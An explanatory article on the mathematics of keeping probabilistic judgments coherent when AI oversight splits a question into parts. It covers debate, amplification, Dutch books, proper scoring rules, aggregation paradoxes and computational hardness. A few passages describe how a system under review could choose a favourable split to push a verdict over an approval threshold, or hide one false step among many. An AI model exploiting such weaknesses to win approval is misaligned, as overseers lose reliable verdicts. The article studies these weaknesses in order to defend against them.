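# Keeping decomposed oversight judgments probabilistically coherent

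## Judging a question in parts

Decomposed oversight is a method of checking an AI system's work when the work is too large or too technical for one judge to assess as a whole. An overseer splits the question ("is this software fit for release?") into subquestions, asks people or other AI models to answer each one separately, and merges their answers into a verdict. Judges are seldom certain, so they often answer with probabilities. The probabilities of related claims limit one another. For example, a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance cannot sensibly give rain with high wind a 40% chance. One person answering both questions would probably notice the clash, but if two people answered one each, neither would see it, and the verdict would depend on whose number the overseer used.

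### Why overseers split questions

Scalable oversight is the problem of how an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. A person can check a photograph's label at a glance, but nobody can judge a national economic policy or the defences of a large computer network that way. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". An overseer could in principle wait for results, but economic growth takes years to show whether a policy worked, so training a model on those results would be very slow. Smaller questions are attractive because people can still answer some of them.

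Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a human expert breaks a hard question into useful subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to predict the answers this process would produce, which gives the human better copies to work with in the next round.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI agents that have learned easier tasks help a person grade the next agent on a harder one. If the new agent writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. Together, the helpers have to check every aspect of the work, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect they miss. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the helpers' mistakes grow from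 one round to the next.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In the recursive form, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the debaters narrow their dispute to one of them, and they repeat the process until the judge can settle what remains. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a debater who states how many prime numbers lie below a very large number. If the total is false, the count for at least one half of the range is also false. The opponent points to that half, and the halving continues until it reaches a single number, which the judge tests. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a more everyday example, in which a dispute over a large code change narrows to which version of a library runs in production.

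These proposals have little track record. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, using a hand-written program instead of a human to split each problem. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical and calls it premature to rank debate against recursive reward modelling.

Every such scheme also needs a rule for combining the answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define a *decomposition* as a choice of subquestions plus a merging rule, which must return the right answer to the original question whenever all the subanswers are right. The simplest rule is AND, under which the claim holds if every subclaim holds. Another is majority vote, where errors are harder to catch when the majority is narrow. Suppose an AI system defends a statistical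 assumption by saying that most of the published papers in a field support it. If it lists two thirds of the papers as supporters and the majority claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed, so an opponent who checks one listed paper at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry. If it lists 50 papers out of 99, one wrong entry overturns the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *stable* when small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the merged answer only a little, so the list of 50 is about as unstable as a majority can be.

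Li and colleagues define their rule for yes-or-no answers, but probabilities are harder to combine. If each of two program modules is sound, then both are sound. If each is *probably* sound, the probability that both are also depends on how often the two fail together, which neither answer includes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are correlated in this way.

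### Three numbers that cannot all be right

Suppose a company that is about to release some software asks three reviewers, separately, for the probability of one claim each. The first gives 0.8 to "the login module is sound", the second gives 0.7 to "the payment module is sound", and the third gives 0.4 to "both are sound". Each number looks plausible on its own, and a manager reading them in three separate reports might accept them all.

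The two elementary claims, that the login module is sound and that the payment module is sound, can each be true or false. This gives four possibilities: both modules are sound, only the login module is, only the payment module is, or neither is. Each complete assignment of true or false to the elementary claims is an *atom*. If n claims can be true or false in any combination, there are 2^n atoms, so twenty modules give over a million.

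A *joint distribution* gives each atom a non-negative probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which it is true. For example, "the login module is sound" is true in two of the four atoms, so its probability is the sum of those two. A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if at least one joint distribution yields all of them, and incoherent otherwise.

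The reviewers' numbers are incoherent. They gave a probability of 0.2 that the login module is unsound, 0.3 that the payment module is unsound, and 0.4 that both are sound. Given the first two answers, the probability that at least one module is unsound is at most their sum, 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if the two are never unsound together. So the probability that both are sound is at least 0.5. It is also at most 0.7, the probability that the payment module is sound. Any value from 0.5 to 0.7 fits the first two answers, but 0.4 is too low.

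| Atom | "Both sound" at its lowest | Modules independent | "Both sound" at its highest | The reviewers' numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Only login sound | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Only payment sound | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Neither sound | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

In every column, the login module has a 0.8 probability of being sound, the payment module has a 0.7 probability, and the entries add up to 1. The last column adds up to 1 only because "neither sound" has a probability of minus 0.1.

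The same fault appears in the *conditional probabilities*. The probability of one claim given another is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the claim taken as given. If the modules are independent, the payment module is sound with probability 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 given a sound login module. This equals its unconditional probability, which is what independence means. With the third reviewer's 0.4, the conditional probability falls to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is a valid value. But the payment module would then have to be sound with probability 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 given an *unsound* login module, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

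Conditional questions matter to oversight because separate answers can leave out what a judge knows. Barnes and Christiano, who ran debates between people, describe in *Debate update* an honest debater who is sure that claims A and B are not both true but has no idea which one is false. The debater can reasonably give each claim 50%, but multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the debater knows the chance is zero. They addressed this by asking for the second probability on the assumption that the first claim is true. The debater then answers 50% for A and 0% for B given A.

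### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Coherence concerns only whether stated probabilities are consistent with one another. *Calibration* compares them with outcomes across many cases. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about 80% of the modules they rate at 0.8 will turn out to be sound. Accuracy measures how close each probability is to the outcome in that case. A reviewer who rates every module at 0.8, in a company where 80% of modules are sound, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling good modules from bad.

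Judges can be coherent and badly wrong. If the three reviewers had said 0.99, 0.99 and 0.985, their numbers would fit together even if half the company's modules were broken. Judges can also be well calibrated but incoherent. Suppose the login reviewer gives 0.8 and the payment reviewer 0.7 for every release, and the company's records match both figures. The third reviewer reads the change log and notices that half of all releases include a hasty change to code that both modules share. Both modules are sound in 40% of those releases and 70% of the rest, so this reviewer reports 0.4 or 0.7 accordingly. All three reviewers are perfectly calibrated, but their numbers are incoherent on every hasty release, and the 0.4 that looks out of line comes from the reviewer who knows most.

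An overseer who finds incoherence knows that something is wrong with a set of answers, but not which answer to distrust. However, the overseer can detect incoherence before the truth is known. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of language models' forecasts about stock returns without using any outcomes. Its measure builds on the Dutch book, a set of bets at the stated probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how the sure loss to the other side serves as a reason to obey the probability axioms. Andrews and Sarkar did not study oversight, but the advantage should carry over, because an overseer can quickly check whether three probabilities are coherent, even if it may take years to learn whether a release was sound.

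Coherence and accuracy may also go together in practice, though neither implies the other. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that, in tests of seven leading language models, persistent incoherence on an item was a sign of inaccuracy.

### Whoever chooses the route chooses the verdict

Now suppose the company approves a release if the probability that both modules are sound is at least 0.5. With the same software and the same reviewers, an overseer who asks the question directly gets 0.4 and rejects the release, while one who asks about each module and multiplies gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and approves it. If the third reviewer has spotted a hasty change, the overseer who multiplies will approve releases that have a fault 60% of the time, but if that reviewer is just too pessimistic, the overseer who asks directly will reject good releases.

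This would be a problem in any organization, but it is worse when the party under review helps choose how the question is split. That happens in the recursive debate protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, where the debater who defends a claim also proposes how to split it. A system that gains from approval would then have a reason to prefer a split that puts the result above the threshold. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither paper works through a case like the release. An overseer who simply multiplies the probabilities of the parts also lacks the defences against fragile splits that both protocols include.

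### Contradiction, dependence on the split, and hidden error

Coherence is only part of the problem, and a reviewer can always achieve it by adjusting their probabilities. There are three separate gaps between the parts of a question and the whole, and closing one can leave the others open.

The gap in the release as it stands is that its answers can contradict each other, as they do here, because no joint distribution yields 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. A little arithmetic exposes the contradiction among three numbers, but contradictions among hundreds of claims at different levels of detail are much harder to find and prevent. AISI's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* lists as an open problem how to keep a model's probability estimates coherent across levels of abstraction.

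A verdict can also depend on the decomposition even when no answers contradict each other. If the reviewers instead gave 0.72 for each module and 0.45 for both, their answers would be coherent, because the probability that both are sound would only have to be at least 0.44. Yet the product of the module answers would be about 0.52, which would still lead to approval of the release, while the direct answer would still lead to rejection. The merging rule is at fault because it assumes that the modules fail independently, and the third answer implies that they do not. One way to look for this gap is to ask a question both ways and compare the results. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wolf and colleagues that did this by comparing direct estimates about a population with estimates combined from its subpopulations.

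A false assumption of independence can cause far larger errors than this. Suppose ten safety checks each miss a certain flaw with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. But they may all miss it three times in ten if they share a blind spot, even though each check's error rate is the same. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which ten research papers each give evidence that a new AI model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own, but all rest on the same unproven assumption about how such models work. Each paper can be correct up to its stated uncertainty while the combined assessment is badly overconfident. Using human reviewers doesn't solve this problem because, as AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out, biases are also highly correlated across people.

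An error hidden among many plausible subclaims is even harder to catch. Suppose an argument needs all of its hundred steps to hold, but exactly one is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one. A careful judge gives each step a probability of 0.99. These answers are coherent and perfectly calibrated, since 99 of the 100 steps are true. Multiplying them gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.37, even though the argument provides no support for it, and a spot check of ten steps has only a one in ten chance of finding the false one. Asking for each step's probability given that all the earlier ones are true would expose the argument only if the judge already had some other reason to think that a step must be false. Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters could deliberately build such arguments in answer to physics questions, and called the difficulty the obfuscated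 arguments problem.

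## Measuring incoherence and merging separate judgments

Contradiction is the easiest of these gaps to measure, because it depends only on the stated numbers and the logical relations between the claims. The standard measure treats every probability as a price. A reviewer who gives 0.8 to "the login module is sound" has to buy or sell a ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 if the module is sound and nothing if it isn't. The reviewers' incoherence is the profit a bettor can guarantee by trading with them.

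### The largest guaranteed profit

In the release example, the bettor sells one ticket on each module, for 0.8 and 0.7, and buys one ticket on "both are sound" for 0.4, which leaves a net 1.1. If exactly one module is sound, the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.1. If both are sound, the bettor pays out 2, collects 1 and keeps 0.1. If neither is sound, no ticket pays and the bettor keeps 1.1. The profit is therefore at least 0.1 on three tickets, or about 0.033 per ticket.

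Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probability theorist, proved in 1937 that such a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. Coherent prices rule one out because they all come from a single joint distribution. Each ticket costs its expected payout under that distribution, so every set of bets has an expected profit of zero and none can make money in every outcome.

The converse follows from geometry. Each atom can be written as a point with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one. For "login sound", "payment sound" and "both sound", the four atoms are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A joint distribution gives a weighted average of these points, so the coherent answers fill the solid with these points as corners, here a tetrahedron. The reviewers' point (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) lies outside it. A flat surface can always separate an outside point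 from such a solid, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a winning bet. Here the surface is the face on which login plus payment minus both equals 1, and the direction is one unit of each module claim against one unit of "both sound", which is the bet above.

With many claims, a linear program can find the most profitable bet. Let p_i be the stated probability of claim i, let b_i be the number of tickets the bettor buys on it (negative for tickets sold), and let M_ij be 1 if claim i is true in atom j and 0 otherwise. Andrews and Sarkar look for the stakes that

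maximize z, subject to Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ≥ z for every atom j, and Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The first sum is the bettor's profit in atom j, so z is the worst-case profit. Without a limit on the total stake, a bettor with a sure profit could double it by doubling every bet. If the answers are coherent, z is zero. The program has one constraint for each atom, so each additional independent claim doubles its size.

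Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the coherent set of answers whose largest single difference from the stated answers is as small as possible. Suppose some coherent set differs from each stated answer by at most d. At the coherent prices, the bettor's expected profit is zero. Moving each price by at most d changes the profit by at most d per ticket, so no bet at the stated prices can guarantee more than d per ticket. In the release example, lowering 0.8 and 0.7 by 1/30 and raising 0.4 by 1/30 gives about 0.767, 0.667 and 0.433, which are only just coherent. So no bet can guarantee more than 1/30 per ticket, and the three-ticket bet guarantees that amount.

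The dual shows that at least one reviewer has to move by 0.033 to make the judgments coherent, and nobody has to move further. It also shows how much incoherence is too little to matter. Reviewers who round to the nearest tenth can each be off by 0.05, so rounding alone could produce a sure profit of up to 0.05 per ticket. Rounding could fully explain the contradiction in the release example, since 0.767, 0.667 and 0.433 round to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Andrews and Sarkar made the same check in their tests of language models, where rounding to four decimal places could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

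The measure also depends on which questions the overseer asks. Adding a claim can raise it but never lower it. An overseer who asks about the two modules but not about their combination will find no incoherence, so a score of zero may only mean that the overseer asked few questions.

### Beaten in every outcome

Reviewers don't actually bet on their judgments, so someone might reasonably ask why a hypothetical loss should worry them. De Finetti also gave an argument for coherence based on accuracy instead of money.

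A scoring rule gives each probability a penalty once the truth is known. Under the squared-error rule, or Brier score, the penalty for a probability x is (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. This rule is proper, meaning that judges minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A reviewer who thinks a claim has a 0.8 probability of being true expects a penalty of 0.16 from reporting 0.8 and 0.1625 from reporting 0.85. Penalizing the absolute difference from the truth would be improper, because the same reviewer would expect a penalty of 0.32 from reporting 0.8 but only 0.2 from reporting 1.

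*Projection* replaces incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones. When squared error measures the distance, the nearest coherent answers in the release example are again 0.767, 0.667 and 0.433. Their total penalty is lower whatever happens:

| Outcome | Penalty for 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | Penalty for 0.767, 0.667, 0.433 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.4900 | 0.4867 | 0.0033 |
| Only login sound | 0.6900 | 0.6867 | 0.0033 |
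| Only payment sound | 0.8900 | 0.8867 | 0.0033 |
| Neither sound | 1.2900 | 1.2200 | 0.0700 |

The smallest reduction, 0.0033, equals the squared distance between the two sets of answers, 3 × (1/30)². This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The total penalty is the squared distance from the answers to the corner of the tetrahedron that represents the actual outcome. The point for the repaired answers is the foot of the perpendicular from the reviewers' point to a face, and the whole tetrahedron is on the other side of that face. The lines from the repaired point to the reviewers' point and to any corner therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. So the squared distance to the corner is greater from the reviewers' point than from the repaired point, by at least the squared length of the perpendicular.

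Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the same result for every proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the answer never makes the penalty jump. Any incoherent set of answers has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every outcome, and no other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. The proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance equal to the extra penalty someone should expect under a given proper rule for reporting one probability when the true one is another. An inequality like the one from Pythagoras's theorem still holds for these distances. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, use the result to show that repairing the answers lowers the penalty in every outcome by at least the distance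 from the original answers to the repaired ones.

The scoring rule can differ from claim to claim, so an overseer can penalize errors about an important module more heavily. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous scoring rules.

### A better total, not a better answer

The guarantee covers only the total penalty, and the reduction can be small. In three of the four outcomes, repair lowers the release reviewers' total penalty by less than one percent. It also changes the third reviewer's 0.4 to 0.433, which raises the penalty on that answer from 0.16 to about 0.188 whenever at least one module is unsound. An overseer who bases the release decision on that answer gets a worse number in those outcomes. If the third reviewer has spotted a hasty change to shared code, 0.4 was the right answer and the repair made it less accurate.

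The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses a simpler case. A trick coin has a known 0.7 chance of landing heads, and a judge gives 0.7 to heads but 0.6 to tails, so the mistake is obviously the 0.6. Squared-error projection still subtracts 0.15 from both answers, leaving 0.55 and 0.45. Every coherent pair that beats the judge's answers in both outcomes puts heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, below its known chance. Given the coin's real chances, the judge's expected penalty is 0.51. Projection lowers it to 0.465, while keeping heads at 0.7 and correcting tails to 0.3 lowers it to 0.42. This correction isn't a guaranteed improvement, because it does worse than the judge's original answers if the coin lands tails, but it is clearly the better forecast. Projection can't produce it because it uses only the two stated numbers, which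 don't show which one is based on evidence.

Projection can also introduce claims that nobody made. The point in a solid nearest to a point outside it is always on the surface. In the release example, that nearest point is on the face where "neither sound" has probability zero. An overseer who read the repaired answers literally would conclude that at least one module is certainly sound, though no reviewer suggested this.

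Finally, the argument assumes that the stated probabilities do not affect what happens. The Encyclopedia describes objections based on cases where they do, such as a person who can read a judge's mind and makes claims true or false in response. This can happen in more ordinary ways in oversight. For example, a low probability for the payment module may prompt the company to fix it, so the outcome then depends on the judge's answer.

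### Different distances, different repairs

Which coherent probabilities are nearest depends on the measure of distance. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines an epidemiologist who gives 0.5 to the claim that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and 0.1 to its negation. Minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to both probabilities and gives 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing a generalized form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies both by the same factor and gives 0.83 and 0.17. For the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes a probability x by −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false, Hess and Levine's formula multiplies both *odds* by the same factor, here 3, and gives 0.75 and 0.25.

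These differences are large because Amira's answers are far from coherent. For the release reviewers, the logarithmic rule gives 0.773, 0.666 and 0.439, which is close to the squared-error repair. But the choice of repair can still change the verdict. If the overseer instead minimizes the total absolute change in the answers, the smallest possible total is 0.1, and one way to achieve it is to leave the module answers alone and raise "both sound" from 0.4 to 0.5. This would meet the company's threshold for approval, while the other two repairs would lead to rejection. It would also lose the guarantee of Predd and colleagues, because raising 0.4 to 0.5 only increases the penalty when a module is unsound.

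Insisting on a proper scoring rule excludes repairs like that one, but it leaves many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a set of answers that scores better than the judge's own answers under one proper rule may not do so under another, so a judge without a settled rule has no particular repair to adopt. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. This is more helpful in oversight than it might be in philosophy, because an overseer usually knows the decision.

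Sometimes the way the answers were produced determines how to merge them. Suppose each reviewer has watched a number of independent cases and reports the fraction in which the claim was true. Hess and Levine show that the coherent set of answers most likely to have produced those reports minimizes a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reports to the repaired answers, with each reviewer weighted by the number of cases they saw. The repair then changes the answer of a reviewer with a thousand cases much less than that of a reviewer with ten. But most subquestions in oversight are about new work, for which nobody has a thousand similar cases to count.

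### Questions whose answers always fit

An overseer can also prevent contradictions by asking only questions whose answers cannot conflict. In the release example, one reviewer could estimate the probability that the login module is sound, a second the probability that the payment module is sound if the login module is, and a third the probability that the payment module is sound if the login module is not. Any three answers between 0 and 1 are consistent. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying along each branch (the chain rule of probability) gives 0.40 for both sound, 0.40 for only login, 0.18 for only payment and 0.02 for neither, which add up to 1. This extends the remedy that Barnes and Christiano used in their debates. The reviewers never need to speak to each other, so the method suits oversight that is divided into parts.

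The disadvantage is that each new claim needs a separate question for every combination of truth and falsity among the earlier claims, so n claims need 2^n − 1 questions. Three claims need seven questions, and twenty need 1,048,575. An overseer who only wants to know whether all twenty claims hold needs only twenty questions, each asking about one claim assuming all the earlier ones are true. But whoever judges the last claim then has to consider what the nineteen others imply about it, which is the kind of work that splitting the question was meant to avoid.

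A Bayesian network reduces the number of questions. It is a diagram with arrows to each claim from the few others that directly affect it, called its parents. The overseer asks about each claim once for every combination of its parents' truth values. If no claim has more than k parents, n claims need at most n × 2^k questions, so twenty claims with at most two parents each need no more than 80. This reduction depends entirely on independence assumptions. The network treats other earlier claims as irrelevant once a claim's parents are known, and someone has to judge whether that is true. If the network leaves out code shared by two modules, its answers will be coherent but as overconfident as those from multiplying the separate probabilities.

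Questions of this kind also hide disagreements that would have warned the overseer. Suppose the login module has a 0.8 probability of being sound, and the payment module has a 0.5 probability of being sound if the login module is. The payment module's overall probability must then be between 0.4 and 0.6. A payment reviewer who would have said 0.7 is never asked for that number, so the overseer doesn't learn of the disagreement.

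An overseer could therefore ask for both kinds of probability and compare them. De Finetti's approach extends to conditional probabilities. If the login module is unsound, a bet on the payment module given a sound login module is called off, and the answer is not scored. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) reports that the betting and scoring tests still accept the same sets of answers, as long as the scoring rule is proper, continuous and bounded. Checking a fixed set of conditional answers is also manageable in principle. A conditional probability of 0.5 requires "both sound" to be half as probable as "login sound", which is a linear equation. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) reduces the check to a series of tests of whether systems of such equations have solutions.

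*Repairing* conditional answers is harder, because the conditional probability itself must change. Suppose the three answers are the probabilities that the login is sound, that the payment is sound given that the login is, and that both are sound. The answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 are coherent, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and so are 0.4, 1 and 0.4. Halfway between them lie 0.6, 0.75 and 0.4, which are incoherent because 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The set of coherent answers is therefore not *convex*, meaning that it doesn't contain every point on the line between any two of its points, and the proof of Predd and colleagues requires a convex set. Because the coherent answers form a curved surface, several of them may be equally close to the incoherent answers being repaired. A program that improves a repair step by step can also get stuck at one that is better than all those nearby but worse than one further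 away.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

So far each question has had one judge. Overseers often want several, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out, but merging the judges' answers can create contradictions that none of the judges made.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

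| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two issues and derives the verdict, but wins if it votes on the verdict directly. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

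They proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting to any rule for combining yes-or-no judgments that meets three conditions. The rule must accept every combination of individually consistent judgments (universal domain), treat all judges alike (anonymity), and treat all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same result (systematicity). If the claims include two elementary ones, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction, no such rule can guarantee group judgments that cover every claim, contain no contradictions and include everything they imply.

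The votes in the table are enough to show this for three judges. Since the rule treats judges alike and claims alike, whether the court accepts a claim can depend only on how many judges support it. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three means accepting "both", because the court must have a view on every claim. But "both" implies "valid contract", which the court has rejected.

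A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can let one person decide, which gives up anonymity. It can hope that its members' views line up, so that the judges can be ordered with the supporters of each claim all at one end. If the number of judges is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every claim. Or the group can give some claims priority, vote on those, and derive the rest.

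When a group votes on the subquestions of a decomposition, it in effect gives those claims priority. List and Pettit were writing about courts, committees and political parties, so applying their work to AI oversight is an inference. In one of their examples, three employees have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim therefore passes by two votes to one, and the group adopts a plan that all three members reject. An overseer who takes majority votes on subclaims and merges the results with AND could likewise release software that every reviewer would have held back.

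### What averaging keeps and loses

List and Pettit deliberately left degrees of confidence out of their analysis, and with probabilities the dilemma can disappear. If each yes in the court's table counts as 1 and each no as 0, the column averages are 2/3 for a valid contract, 2/3 for a breach and 1/3 for liability, which are coherent. Averaging satisfies all three of List and Pettit's conditions. If every judge is coherent and answers every question, the average is also coherent, because a weighted average of points in a convex solid stays inside it. The contradiction returns only if the court rounds each average to yes or no. An overseer can avoid it by keeping the probabilities and applying a threshold only to the final answer.

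Averaging does not preserve independence, however. Suppose two reviewers each regard the modules as independent. One gives 0.9 to each module being sound, and so 0.81 to both, while the other gives 0.5 to each and 0.25 to both. Their averages are 0.7 for each module and 0.53 for both, but 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. With the company's threshold of 0.5, averaging the direct answers leads to approval, while multiplying the averages for each module leads to rejection. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey the general point that the distributions under which two claims are independent do not form a convex set. The extra 0.04 can be justified. If the overseer doesn't know which reviewer to believe, finding that the login module is sound is some evidence for the optimistic reviewer, and therefore for the payment module being sound too. Multiplying the averages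 leaves out this connection.

An overseer can also pool judgments by averaging their odds geometrically, which gives more influence to confident judges. With answers of 0.99 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.745, while the geometric average of the odds corresponds to 0.91. Hess and Levine show that the two averages are projections under different distances, so choosing a distance for repair also means choosing how to average. Pettigrew points out that geometric averages of coherent probabilities may not add up to 1 and then need rescaling.

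If the judges are themselves incoherent, averaging their answers usually leaves the result incoherent. Pettigrew gives Amira a colleague, Benito, who puts 0.2 on the pandemic claim and 0.6 on its negation. Their plain average is 0.35 for each. Somewhat reassuringly, Andrews and Sarkar showed that the sure profit against averaged answers is never greater than the average of the sure profits against the separate sets. The overseer still has to repair the incoherence, and it can matter whether this happens before or after averaging. Rescaling each person's answers and then averaging gives the pandemic a probability of about 0.54, while averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.5. With squared-error repair, both orders give 0.5. Pettigrew proved that the order never matters for ordinary averaging with squared-error repair when the claims are exclusive and cover every possibility, and that it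 doesn't matter for geometric pooling with rescaling either.

Averaging can also fail when judges answer different questions, even if each judge is coherent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with two events, p and q, and their conjunction. Alice gives 0.75 to p and 0.20 to q. Bob gives 0.60 to p and 0.40 to "p and q". Chris gives 0 to both q and "p and q". Each judge's answers are coherent, but the averages are about 0.67 for p, 0.10 for q and 0.20 for "p and q". These averages are incoherent because they make the conjunction twice as probable as q. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* therefore lists two requirements for averaging: every expert must be coherent and must answer every question.

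Decomposed oversight breaks the second requirement by design. In the release example each reviewer answers one question, so there is nothing to average, and each reviewer is trivially coherent on their own. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, finds far fewer proposals for this situation than for judges who share a list of questions, and rejects four of them. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed pooling all the answers and projecting them together, and found that this made real human forecasts more accurate. When coherent judges answer the same questions, the method gives their ordinary average. For Alice, Bob and Chris it leaves p at about 0.67 and sets both q and "p and q" to 0.15. These numbers are coherent, but they imply that q can never happen without p. Neither Alice nor Bob said this, and Chris implied it only by giving q a probability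 of zero.

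## Why exact coherence becomes intractable

Osherson and Vardi's method repairs the answers to all the claims together. Checking a few related answers at a time can expose some contradictions, as one small sum did in the release example, but others appear only in the whole set of claims. No known method always finds those quickly.

### Contradictions that no pair reveals

Suppose an overseer wants to predict how three auditors will vote on a release. Each auditor has a 0.5 probability of approving it. Three colleagues have each worked with a different pair of auditors, and each gives a 0.9 probability that their pair will disagree. These numbers are coherent for any one pair, since the first auditor alone can approve with probability 0.45, the second alone with 0.45, both with 0.05 and neither with 0.05.

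But an auditor can only approve or reject, so at least two of the three must vote the same way. At most two of the three pairs can disagree, so the three probabilities of disagreement can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.7. A bettor who sells one ticket on each disagreement collects 2.7 and pays out at most 2, for a sure profit of 0.7, or about 0.23 per ticket. That is seven times the incoherence in the release example, yet an overseer who checked every pair would find nothing wrong.

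The example resembles a parable that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960 and that *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks each suitor to predict which ones contain a gem. The suitor must then open two boxes that he has predicted to be both full or both empty. He always finds one full and one empty. No way of filling the three boxes in advance could produce this result every time, and a suitor who guessed at random should be right about both opened boxes one time in four. Because each suitor opens only two boxes, nobody observes the impossibility directly.

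Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem. Liang and colleagues extend the parable to a ring with any odd number of boxes, in which neighbours always differ. Suppose 101 auditors sit in a ring and every neighbouring pair is certain to disagree. Their votes would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number. But any 100 of them can alternate, so every check that covers 100 auditors or fewer will pass. The guaranteed profit per ticket from betting against these judgments also shrinks as the ring grows. With 101 auditors, a bettor can guarantee a total profit of 1 only by trading 101 tickets. That is about 0.01 per ticket, which is smaller than the error that rounding to the nearest tenth could introduce.

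### Deciding whether answers are coherent

With many claims, an overseer might want to solve either of two different computational problems. One is to check whether *any* joint distribution fits the stated probabilities. The other is to maintain one particular joint distribution and compute further probabilities from it.

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether stated probabilities are coherent *probabilistic satisfiability*. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, traces it to George Boole's work of 1854 and explains why it is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for all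 of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

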